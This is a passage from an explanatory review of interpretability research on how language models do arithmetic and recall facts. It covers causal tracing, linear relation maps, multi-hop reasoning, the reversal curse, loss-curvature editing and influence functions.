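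*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) summarizes tests of this account on ten-digit sums. Errors were common where Φ was close to a whole number and rare elsewhere, and the wrong digits were often off by one. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that in some models, mistakes on these close carries are roughly independent. If such a model gets each close carry wrong 2 percent of the time, it should fail on about 26 percent of sums with 15 of them. So for addition, we can predict fairly well which problems models are likely to get wrong.

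The same formula does not work for multiplication. Bolton and colleagues gave five small models 16,991 problems, ranging from one-digit by one-digit to three-digit by four-digit. When they fitted the formula to the errors of Qwen3.5-2B on two-digit problems, it did worse than assuming the same error rate everywhere. Long multiplication adds several partial products, so carries are larger and depend on more digits. In 99 × 99, the tens column produces a carry of 17.

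The mistakes still had a pattern. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1 percent on average. It got 3,542 tens digits wrong, and in 92.7 percent of these cases the wrong digit and the right one were both even or both odd, compared with about 44 percent expected by chance. If the right digit was 4, for example, the model was much more likely to write 2 or 6 than 3 or 5. In the two highest columns, 64 and 85 percent of the wrong digits were off by one, although these columns had fewer errors.

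Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks parity more reliably than exact digits, which would fit a representation on circles, but their data do not fully support this. Whether a tens digit is odd depends on the product's remainder after division by 20. A period-2 circle gives only the parity of the whole product, so the model would need a period-20 circle, like one that Feucht and colleagues found for addition in Llama 3.1 8B, or a separate representation of each digit. Heuristics for remainders could also produce the pattern. Bolton and colleagues examined only the models' answers, so they cannot say which explanation is right.

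The pattern also varied between models. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, 69.5 percent of wrong tens digits had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit, while in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B the share was no higher than chance. Llama and Gemma got fewer than 30 percent of the problems right, so they may have been guessing too often for a pattern to appear. But Qwen3.5-0.8B was only slightly more accurate than Qwen3.5-2B (60.8 percent versus 56.4), so two models with similar scores can make quite different mistakes.

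## How language models recall facts: evidence from circuits

A language model can work out a sum it has never seen, but it can't work out from the name "Miles Davis" that Davis played the trumpet, so it must have stored that fact. Recall may still not be pure lookup, because the model also has to get from the wording of a question to the right stored fact, and it could use the same steps for millions of facts. Circuit studies have tried to find out which parts of recall are specific to one fact and which are shared.

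Most of these studies break a fact into a subject (Miles Davis), a relation (plays the instrument) and an attribute (trumpet). The prompt gives the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the attribute.

### From the subject to the answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues traced how GPT-2 and GPT-J recall facts in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). They gave each model about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which is followed by "Apple". They found three steps. First, early and middle MLP layers add information about Beats Music to the residual stream at the last token of its name. Next, information about the relation, "is owned by", reaches the last position in the prompt. Attention heads in the upper layers then extract the matching attribute from the name's position.

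To study the first step, the researchers converted the vector at the end of the subject's name into a ranking of words. They counted how many of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose from layer to layer to nearly 50 percent, whereas averaging the name's initial embeddings gave 4 percent in GPT-2. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Some associations were wrong. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, GPT-2's top words included "Indonesia" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

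When the subject comes first, this enrichment can't depend on the question, because each position in these models can use only earlier text. The model therefore looks up many attributes of Beats Music, although only one is needed to complete the prompt. Most of the enrichment comes from the MLP layers. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at the subject's last token reduced the share of related words by about 88 percent, while doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30 percent.

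To study the other two steps, Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to certain earlier positions, over several neighboring layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, mainly in earlier layers, so information about the relation seems to reach the last position first. In 68 percent of GPT-2's prompts, the final answer ranked first among all words in the output of at least one attention layer. That answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the attention layers do more than copy the most prominent attribute.

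Attention layers probably do some of the lookup, in addition to moving facts stored in MLP layers. In 30 percent of these extractions in GPT-2, and 39 percent in GPT-J, the weights of a single attention head linked part of the subject's name to the answer.

### Causal tracing

The idea that MLP layers look up facts at the end of the subject's name comes largely from Meng, Bau and colleagues' *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They developed causal tracing, a form of activation patching that runs a model three times on the same prompt. In one of their examples, the prompt is "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the answer is "Seattle".

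In the clean run, the researchers save all the model's activations. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one activation from the clean run. The effect of that activation is

effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

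Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points at layer 15 of 48. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Restoring the residual stream at the last position in the prompt also had a large effect in the final layers, as expected just before the model gives its answer.

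Meng and colleagues then restored early activations while keeping that token's later MLP outputs at their corrupted values. The early activations lost most of their effect, so they mattered mainly because the middle MLP layers processed them.

These results show where information is present in the activations, but not where the weights store the fact. A restored activation includes everything earlier layers added to it, and the model may store the same fact in more than one place. Meng and colleagues hypothesized that a middle MLP layer stores the fact, but Geva and colleagues cite later evidence that changing weights elsewhere can change the same answer.

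Newer models only partly match this pattern. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models, using 100 facts that each model recalled correctly. GPT and Llama models showed the original pattern. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers had the largest effect. But holding those layers at their corrupted values barely reduced the recovery, so the researchers also set layer outputs to zero. Zeroing attention outputs damaged recall more than zeroing MLP outputs.

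Attention has to bring the tokens of a name together before any layer can look it up, so damage to this step would disrupt recall wherever the facts are stored. Choe and colleagues' conclusion that Qwen models store facts mostly in attention therefore doesn't follow from these tests.

The broad outline of how models recall facts has held up better than the claims about exactly where in the network recall happens. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) still describes a model as first enriching its representation of the subject, then extracting the fact through attention.

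### Looking up an athlete's sport

The Fact Finding project at Google DeepMind tried to work out how MLP layers enrich a name. It studied one small task in the language model Pythia 2.8B, recalling whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. The researchers isolated five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons, that gave the right sport for 86 percent of a filtered set of athletes.

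The input to these layers is roughly a vector for the first name plus a vector for the surname. The layers have to respond to the combination, since Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball but someone called Michael Duncan may not have. A single neuron can detect one combination by computing

f(m + j − 1)

where m is 1 if the first name is Michael, j is 1 if the surname is Jordan, and f turns negative values into 0. The result is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for everyone else.

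The team's first hypothesis was that many neurons work like this in parallel. To save space, each would respond to several athletes, and the right sport would get the most support overall. Three tests went against it:

- The five layers should not have depended on one another, but cutting the connections between them hurt performance.
- The same neurons should have mattered for every fact about a person. For nine facts about Michael Jordan, the importance of each neuron was almost uncorrelated between facts, except for two that were both years.
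- The neurons that fed the answer should have detected the combinations themselves. The researchers measured how much more a neuron responded to a full name than its responses to the two separate names would predict. Typically, only about 23 percent of this extra response arose in those neurons, and the rest came from earlier layers.

The second hypothesis, "hash and lookup", was that early layers scramble the names so that Michael Jordan and Michael Smith no longer have similar vectors, and later layers look up the scrambled version. Scrambling would help because, as in addition, a simple neuron is limited: if it responds to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, it must also respond to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan.

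A probe for the athlete's sport was right about 50 percent of the time on the layers' input, compared with 33 percent by chance, and it improved fairly steadily from layer to layer. If the layers only scrambled the names, the probe should have done no better than chance until the lookup began. The layers also produced larger outputs for real athletes' names than for unfamiliar combinations of the same names. They did partly break the simple sum of first name and surname, so a mixed version of the hypothesis may be right, but the team found such a version very hard to test.

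One neuron was easier to interpret. It responded more strongly to a random baseball player than to a random athlete from another sport about 89 percent of the time, and switching it off increased the model's error on baseball players. But it partly strengthened a signal from earlier layers, and it also responded to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in "External Links". The researchers concluded that they had mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup.

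### Whether memorization has meaningful steps

In a companion article, Google DeepMind argues that this failure is unsurprising. It distinguishes microfeatures, which apply to one input or a few closely related ones, from macrofeatures, which many inputs share. "Is Michael Jordan" is a microfeature, and "first name is George" is a macrofeature. In a pure memorization task, no macrofeature of the input helps determine the answer, because if one did, past examples would help with new ones. Any intermediate value must therefore be either irrelevant to the answer or an arbitrary combination of microfeatures. If so, researchers can't divide the lookup into meaningful steps, and the only complete explanation is the full table of inputs and answers.

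The feature "plays basketball" is meaningful and shared by many athletes, but it can't explain how the model looks up an athlete's sport, because the model has this feature only after the lookup.

The argument follows almost directly from the definition of pure memorization, so it is hard to dispute, but it applies only to facts that are completely independent of one another. Few real facts are, and a model can use the links between them as heuristics. The argument also concerns only what the intermediate values mean, not how the lookup works. For example, every step is known in the fact-storing MLP layers that Dugan and colleagues constructed, even though the codes for the answers are arbitrary.

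The argument implies a limit on predicting behavior, because even a full understanding of the lookup mechanism would not show which sport a model has stored for an obscure athlete. To find out, one would have to ask the model, read out that entry, or learn what the training data contained.

### Relations as linear maps

There is more structure in what happens after the lookup. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that a simple formula can often replace the rest of the model's calculation:

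answer vector ≈ β W s + b

Here s is the enriched vector for the subject, taken from an intermediate layer. The matrix W and the vector b depend on the relation, and the number β corrects for W underestimating the size of changes. To find W, the researchers took eight example subjects and measured how small changes in their vectors affected the model's final vector. They then tested whether the formula gave the same next token as the model for other subjects. In GPT-J, it did more than 60 percent of the time for almost half of the 47 relations they tried. The formula worked much worse on the subjects' initial embeddings, before enrichment.

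Researchers can also invert the formula to calculate a change to the vector for Miles Davis that should make the model answer "guitar", then insert the changed vector to test whether it does.

Linearity alone does not show that the model has finished looking up the fact, because a matrix can itself be a lookup table, like the associative memory described earlier. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear map for each relation and applied it to the subjects of all the others. The maps often worked for related questions. For example, the maps for a capital city's country and a food's country of origin both seem to rely on a general "country of" property. A table of capital cities would have no entries for foods, so the maps must partly be reading something already present in the subjects' vectors.

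Because the maps overlap so much, Christ and colleagues could replace 47 of them, which had about 788 million parameters in total, with a joint model that had fewer than one million. The evidence that such joint models generalize is weaker. On new subjects from a larger set of relations, they were right 42 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for always guessing the most common answer.

Linear maps reproduce some relations poorly. In the open model OLMo 3 7B, Rohweder and colleagues found that a linear map gave the same answer as the model for 87.5 percent of countries' capitals but only 7.5 percent of people's fathers. They suspected that the difference depended on how prominent the answer was in the subject's vector. To test this, they measured which words the model was likely to produce after the neutral prompt "{} is known for", with the subject's name in the gap. Linear maps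 tended to work better for relations where the model's answers ranked higher by this measure, with a correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations.

The measure used no information about the relation, so the result fits the idea that models look up prominent attributes as soon as they read a name. It does not show how they recall less prominent ones. The scores also need careful interpretation because the researchers compared only the first token of each answer, which was "University" for 54 of the 91 people whose university the model had to name.

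### Signals that add up

In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) examined how Pythia 2.8B selects among the attributes it has looked up. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", they measured how much each attention head and MLP layer directly raised or lowered the score of each possible answer. They also split each head's contribution by the part of the prompt it came from.

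Some heads read mainly from the subject and favored things associated with the Colosseum, such as "Rome" and "Italy". Others read mainly from the relation and favored countries in general, including "Italy" and "Spain". A third group did both, and MLP layers also favored countries. The model adds all these contributions together. A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows why this works:

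| Candidate | Support from the subject | Support from the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Rome | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Spain | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The subject alone would give "Rome", and the relation alone would not distinguish Italy from Spain. Each signal narrows the possible answers, as heuristics do in arithmetic.

Subject heads raise the scores of the attributes they extract even when those attributes are irrelevant to the question. A head that extracts "basketball" from Michael Jordan's name still raises its score when the question is which country Jordan is from. This mechanism should therefore produce two kinds of mistakes: true facts about the subject that answer a different question, and answers of the right kind that belong to another subject. Chughtai and colleagues found both among the model's high-scoring wrong candidates.

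The linear maps and the added signals are compatible with Google DeepMind's argument, since they mostly describe how a model reads out attributes after finding them. The relation heads, for example, favor countries in much the same way whatever the subject is, so the model still has to store the link from "Colosseum" to "Italy".

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Some questions require two stored facts. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might recall that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas, capitals and Austin.

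Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to make "Austin" a more likely output. A shortcut from Dallas to Austin operated alongside this path.

When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital left the Texas features mostly unchanged, and the model gave answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

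The swap shows that the state is an intermediate value that affects the answer. Each step is still a lookup, but the second one can work for any city in the state. The model therefore doesn't need a separate entry linking each city to its state's capital, although it may have entries for some.

### Telling two lookups from a shortcut

Correct answers to such questions can easily give a false impression of how a model reached them. If asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model might answer "the United States" because Johansson is American, not because Los Angeles hosted the 1984 Games.

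*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) looked for the intermediate step in 45,595 questions that combined facts in 52 ways. In a question about the mother of the singer of "Superstition", for example, the intermediate step is identifying the singer as Stevie Wonder. The researchers tested whether the description made the model recall Wonder internally, and whether stronger recall brought its answer closer to the one it gives when asked directly about Wonder's mother. For up to 23 percent of the question types, they found strong evidence of both steps in more than 80 percent of cases. The evidence was much less consistent across all types.

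Invented facts give more control because a model can't have seen the combined answer before. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models on statements such as "Kevin's favorite programming language is Python", then asked who created Kevin's favorite programming language. The models often answered correctly without writing intermediate steps, and they could not have memorized the answer. When both facts were invented, the models failed to combine them after learning them separately, but succeeded if the two facts appeared together in training or in the prompt.

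A possible explanation is that a model passes through its layers only once per token, so it has to find the first answer early enough for a later layer to look up the second. Ravfogel and colleagues give a construction in which each step has its own layer and every layer holds a full table of facts. A model may store a newly learned fact only in layers that come too early for the second step. A familiar fact, such as who created Python, may be available in several places because it appeared in many contexts during training. This would explain the results with invented facts, but those experiments did not test where the models stored the facts.

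More recent models do much better on facts they already know. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, from January 2026, tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. A model is unlikely to have memorized the answer to such a combined question. Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent of two-step questions and 34 percent of three-step questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 scored 31 and 7 percent, better than the newer Opus 4.5.

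If the models know the individual facts and each added step succeeds independently at the two-step rate, Gemini should answer 36 percent of three-step questions correctly (0.60 × 0.60) and Opus 4 about 10 percent. Both figures are close to the actual results. The calculation is rough, because the two-step and three-step questions may differ in other ways, but it suggests that each added lookup can fail separately.

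### The reversal curse

Models can also recall some facts in only one direction. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that a model that learns "A is B" from its training text often cannot answer a question that gives B and asks for A.

"The Reversal Curse" reports experiments in which GPT-3 and Llama models were trained further on facts about invented people, such as that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. Some facts always appeared with the name first and others with the description first. For facts with the description first, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name 96.7 percent of the time when a newly worded prompt supplied the description. For facts with the name first, it almost never produced the name from the description, and it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. Adding paraphrases did not help,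 nor did training on other facts in both orders.

Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It correctly named a celebrity's parent (for example, Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer) 79 percent of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity child only 33 percent of the time. This comparison is less controlled, because people write much more about celebrities than about their parents. GPT-4 is far weaker than the best models of 2026, so the percentages may no longer be typical.

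The recall pathway can explain why a model that names Tom Cruise's mother may fail to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. When the model reads "Tom Cruise", its MLP layers can add information about his mother. When it reads "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", they add whatever the model has stored under that name, which may not include Tom Cruise. The associative memory W has the same limitation because it maps a key to its value, W k ≈ v. Multiplying the value by the transposed matrix would approximately recover the key, Wᵀv ≈ k, so the weights contain the information needed for the reverse question, but the network only multiplies by W.

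Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, constructed an MLP memory that can retrieve a fact's answer, subject or relation. For each pair of subject and answer, it has a separate unit for each of these three tasks. A memory with only the units for retrieving answers would have the reversal curse.

Berglund and colleagues found that models can overcome the reversal curse when a fact appears in the prompt, where attention can access both names directly. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Olga Golovneva and colleagues trained models on ordinary text and on copies with the word order reversed but names kept intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions. This training seems to make models store facts in both directions rather than learn a general rule for reversing facts learned in one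 direction.

### Paraphrased, reversed and combined questions

Linking a particular subject to its attributes is the part of recall that most clearly depends on lookup. Many facts share the steps of assembling names, reading the relation and choosing among attributes, so models may need few examples to learn these steps once the facts are in place. Huang and colleagues trained a small transformer that already stored facts to complete prompts like "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?" by naming the relation and then the answer. Training on as few as eight such sequences often gave high accuracy.

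This division leads to different expectations for different changes to a question:

| Change to the question | What the model needs | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| New wording of the relation | The same stored fact | Usually right |
| An obscure name similar to a famous one | A distinct vector for the obscure name | Sometimes a fact about the famous namesake |
| Reversed order | A fact stored under the other name | Often wrong unless training covered that order |
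| Two familiar facts combined | Two lookups in the right order | Less reliable than either fact alone |
| Two new facts, learned separately | The second fact in a late enough layer | Usually wrong without written steps |
| The needed facts in the prompt | Attention to the right parts of the prompt | Much more often right |

The second row reflects errors Rohweder and colleagues found, in which the model confused obscure actors with other people or things with the same last name. A test that only rephrases questions would miss most of these failures. Such a test can show that a model reliably finds a fact from one direction, but it gives little evidence about whether the model can reverse that fact or combine it with another.

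## Tracing answers to groups of weights and to training data

Circuit studies usually examine one task at a time, so they don't easily show whether a model's arithmetic is closer to its recall of facts or to its reasoning. Two other methods compare many tasks in the same model. One removes a group of weights and measures which abilities get worse, and the other estimates which training documents each answer depends on.

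### Loss curvature

A small change to a trained network's weights raises the loss steeply in some directions and barely at all in others. Near a minimum, a step of size ε in a given direction raises the loss by about ½hε², where h is the curvature in that direction. The loss on a single memorized example tends to be sharply curved, because a small change to the right weights can destroy the memory.

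*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) points out that averaging curvature over many inputs reverses this pattern. Suppose 10,000 inputs all use one direction, with a curvature of 1 for each, and only one of them uses another direction, with a curvature of 100. The average curvature is 1 for the shared direction and 0.01 for the other. Directions that many inputs use therefore stay curved on average, while directions that only one input uses look nearly flat. Sorting directions by average curvature should roughly sort them by how widely the model uses them.

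The full set of curvatures is far too large to compute for a language model, so the researchers used an approximation called K-FAC, which treats each weight matrix W separately. They ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model and recorded the vectors entering W, along with gradients showing how the loss responds to changes in W's output. From these they found a set of input directions vⱼ, each with a strength μⱼ, and a set of output directions uᵢ, each with a strength λᵢ. One can then write the matrix as a sum of components:

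W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where component (i, j) has a curvature of about λᵢμⱼ

Each component is a matrix like the terms of the associative memory described earlier. A component has high curvature when ordinary text strongly activates its input direction and the loss is sensitive to its output direction.

The researchers edited MLP layers 23 to 25 of the open language model OLMo-2 7B. They kept just enough of the most curved components to make up 60 percent of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They needed examples of memorized text only to choose the layers and the threshold.

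The researchers could check this in an image classifier because they had given a tenth of its training images random labels and so knew what it had memorized. Before the low-curvature components were removed, the network returned the random label for 81.6 percent of these images and the true label for 10.5 percent. Afterward, it returned the random label for 3.5 percent and the true label for 66.5 percent, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent. The low-curvature components therefore held many of the memorized labels. Like the small networks trained with wrong sums, the classifier had learned much of the rule despite the wrong labels.

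### What the language model kept

The effect on OLMo-2 7B varied widely by task:

| Kind of task | Share of original score kept | Example (percent correct, before and after) |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | Boolean expressions: 76.4, 81.2 |
| Questions with a source text | 93–99% | TriviaQA with a Wikipedia page: 76.0, 72.0 |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% | TriviaQA: 78.0, 64.8 |
| Mathematics | 66–74% | GSM8K word problems: 67.5, 44.7 |
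| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% | Training passages: 99.9, 3.4 |

The two TriviaQA rows are the most informative comparison because they differ mainly in whether the prompt includes a page containing the answer. The model kept 95 percent of its score with the page and 83 percent without it.

Guessing explains little of the pattern, although it keeps scores up on some of the reasoning tests, which have only two possible answers. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the model's margin over random guessing shrank only from 36.3 to 35.4 points.

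In BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tests, the largest losses were on tasks that involve numbers. Accuracy fell from 29.2 to 11.6 percent on multi-step arithmetic and from 62.4 to 39.6 percent on counting objects, but rose from 56.4 to 60.8 percent on logical deductions about three objects. The range of 66 to 74 percent for mathematics therefore understates the damage to some calculations.

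In one word problem, the edit damaged only the final addition. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original model worked out that Charleston has 80 and Toulouse has 160, then wrote that 20 + 80 + 160 = 260. The edited model wrote the same solution word for word up to the last sum, which it gave as 220. Other solutions changed more.

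Among facts, accuracy fell most for the rare ones. Accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78 percent of its original value, while accuracy at naming a country's largest city hardly changed. Merullo and colleagues ordered the relations only roughly by frequency, using results from an earlier OLMo model, but the pattern suggests that common facts come to rely on components that many inputs share, so the weights do not encode all facts in the same way.

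### Two readings of the arithmetic loss

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for why arithmetic behaves more like recall than like logic. The model may have memorized individual problems, or it may calculate with precise mechanisms that it uses for little else. Their experiment can't distinguish these, because curvature depends on how often the model uses a component on the sampled text. Calculations are a small part of ordinary text, so a mechanism used for every sum could have curvature almost as low as that of a stored fact.

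Measuring curvature again on a large and varied set of sums could separate the explanations. Shared machinery should then move to the high-curvature end, while stored answers should stay at the flat end because each would still be used for only one sum.

Researchers could also examine which sums fail after the removal. If the model had stored each answer separately, it might lose 347 + 285 but keep 347 + 286, and the losses should correlate with how often each sum occurred in training, which researchers could count because OLMo-2's training data is public. Damage to a shared mechanism should instead affect groups of sums that have a digit or a range in common. It might also affect questions about months, if OLMo-2 uses the same addition module for both, as Llama 3.1 8B does.

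The circuit studies are evidence for narrow mechanisms rather than stored answers, because the important neurons respond to patterns that many problems share. But those studies examined other models, and one of the tests here used only two-digit sums and differences, whose answers a 7-billion-parameter model could easily store. The answer of 220 is wrong only in the tens digit, which would be consistent with a damaged mechanism, but a single example is weak evidence.

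*CrispEdit* (2026) and *CurvDelta* (2026) describe methods that confine edits to low-curvature directions to protect a model's other abilities. If arithmetic and recall of rare facts depend on those directions, they are the abilities most worth checking after an edit.

### Influence functions

The second design starts from the training data. The direct way to find out whether an answer depends on a document would be to remove the document, retrain the model and see how the answer's probability changes. Retraining a large model millions of times is impossible, so researchers estimate the result with an influence function:

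influence ≈ ∇log p(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(document)

The first factor is the direction that would make the answer more likely, and the last is the direction in which training on the document pushes the weights. If the two align, the document supports the answer. H contains the curvatures of the loss, and its inverse gives extra weight to flat directions, where a single document can move the weights further before the loss on the rest of the data offsets its push.

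In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two language models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million pieces of training text (about 2.5 billion tokens) for 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. The reasoning questions required two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving a linear equation. The models wrote out their steps, and the scores covered the whole written solution.

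To check the method, the researchers removed influential documents from a smaller fine-tuning dataset and retrained the 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

### Which documents mattered

For each question, Ruis and colleagues searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer. They found it for 55 percent of the smaller model's factual questions and 30 percent of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4 percent and zero, even though they also counted cases where the steps appeared in separate documents.

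For arithmetic, a lack of answers in the sample is unlikely to explain their absence from the top documents. A search of a random part of the sample found steps for 13 of the 20 questions in documents outside the top 500. For slopes and equations, the same search found only three steps, so the absence of answers from the top documents is much less informative.

The evidence for shared documents is stronger. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence answers to other slope questions similarly, even with different numbers. Factual questions mostly showed no such correlation. Documents that explain how to calculate a slope, as a formula or in code, appeared among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. Some of the correlation came from the format of the written steps, but similar-looking control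 questions that required no reasoning mostly showed no correlation.

We would expect this if the models had learned a procedure from examples with other numbers. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) supports the same link from the training side, because training on particular kinds of algorithm-generated text improved particular algorithmic skills.

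The main limitation is that the sample covers only a small part of the training data. Ruis and colleagues consider the opposite conclusion, that reasoning depends on rare documents the sample missed, but they think it unlikely, partly because the influential documents they found were so clearly relevant. They also left out attention weights and later fine-tuning, and chose reasoning tasks on which the models were at least 80 percent accurate.

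If "7 × 3 = 21" occurs thousands of times in the training data, removing one occurrence should change almost nothing, so no single document would have much influence even if the model looks the product up. The method is therefore better at detecting dependence on a few documents than at ruling out lookup of a very common answer.

This study and the curvature study measured different parts of the answer, so they can both be right even though one finds that mathematics behaves like recall and the other finds that it doesn't. Most of a written solution consists of choosing and arranging steps, and the sheep problem shows that a model can still do this after losing the ability to work out a sum. Both results would make sense if the models learned the overall method from many documents and relied on more specialized weights for each calculation.

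### Accuracy and frequency

A simpler approach is to count how often the parts of a question occur in the training data. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues did this for GPT-J, whose training data is public, in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022). They asked it to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers up to 50, with two worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most common tenth than when it was among the rarest tenth, though even the rarest tenth occurred millions of times. For addition, the gap was 16.8 points.

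There is also causal evidence linking factual answers to training data. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. As this number rose from 10 to 10,000, the accuracy of the language model BLOOM-176B rose from 25 to more than 55 percent. Greater difficulty does not explain the low accuracy on questions with few relevant documents, since people given the relevant text did best on those questions. The researchers then trained a smaller model twice, once with all the documents and once without those relevant to a sample of questions. Removing the documents sharply lowered accuracy on the questions that originally had many of them.

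*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades and colleagues, 2024) compared four kinds of task in the Pythia models. Scores on all four generally rose with the amount of related training text. The paper also tested whether the probabilities a model gave to answers followed how often matching phrases from the question and answer occurred together in the training data. This relationship was strongest for trivia and not significant for translation or GSM8K word problems. The result for word problems is weak evidence, because these models solved fewer than 5 percent of them.

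In the newest study, *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the frequencies directly. They trained small models to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is larger, but France appears about three times as often in their training data. Early in training, the models chose whichever country they had seen more often. Later they favored the country in a particular position in the question, and finally their choices followed the true areas. When the researchers evened out how often each country appeared, the early preference for frequent countries became much weaker and correct answers came sooner.

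The same order largely held in OLMo-2 32B, which learned from ordinary text. At the earliest available checkpoint, frequency best predicted the model's choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task, including most of those that asked for the smaller item, where the more common name is usually wrong.

### Why frequency effects do not prove lookup

*Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (Ben Slama and Armetta, 2026) cites the multiplication result as showing that a network is "limited to reproducing memorized sequences". That conclusion does not follow from the result, and Razeghi and colleagues themselves make no causal claim.

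A procedure can also work better on common inputs. The arithmetic circuits described earlier all start from a stored vector for each number. If training has given a rare number a less accurate vector, every product involving it will be less accurate, even if the later steps are shared with other numbers. More text about a topic can also teach a better procedure, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that models were more likely to represent a relation with a single linear map, shared across its subjects, when those subjects and their answers occurred together more often in the training data (correlation 0.82).

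Frequency can also bias a model that has learned the right method. Chan and colleagues' small models remained more accurate when the right answer was the more common name, even late in training, when the true values had become the best predictor of the models' choices.

Other properties of numbers also vary with their frequency. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) notes that larger numbers are probably rarer in training data and split into more tokens. Keeping the first number below 100 limits this problem, but round numbers such as 20 and 50 are still both common and easy to multiply.

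Counting whole problems would be more informative than counting single numbers, because a table of products has a separate entry for each pair of numbers. Razeghi and colleagues came closer to this by counting how often the two numbers occurred within a few words of each other. The gap for multiplication was 79.3 points, hardly larger than the 77.6 for the first number alone. It reached 89.9 points when they counted the first number together with the right answer. The larger gap might reflect stored products, or small products might just be both common and easy.

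Equal accuracy on common and rare numbers doesn't prove that a model uses a procedure either. After eight examples, GPT-J converted decades to years almost perfectly for both. It may have learned to append a zero, but with accuracy near 100 percent there was little room for a gap, whatever method it used.

A stronger test would be to retrain the model, as in the experiment on facts, after deleting every occurrence of certain sums from the training data while keeping the numbers in them about as common as before. The retrained model should fail on the deleted sums if it looks up whole sums, but still get most of them right if it computes them.

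## What editing experiments reveal about stored answers and shared procedures

Researchers can change the weights of a trained model and check which answers change. This takes less computation than deleting sums from the training data and retraining the model. As with the two addition tables, changing a stored answer should affect only that answer, while changing a step of a shared procedure should affect every answer that depends on it.

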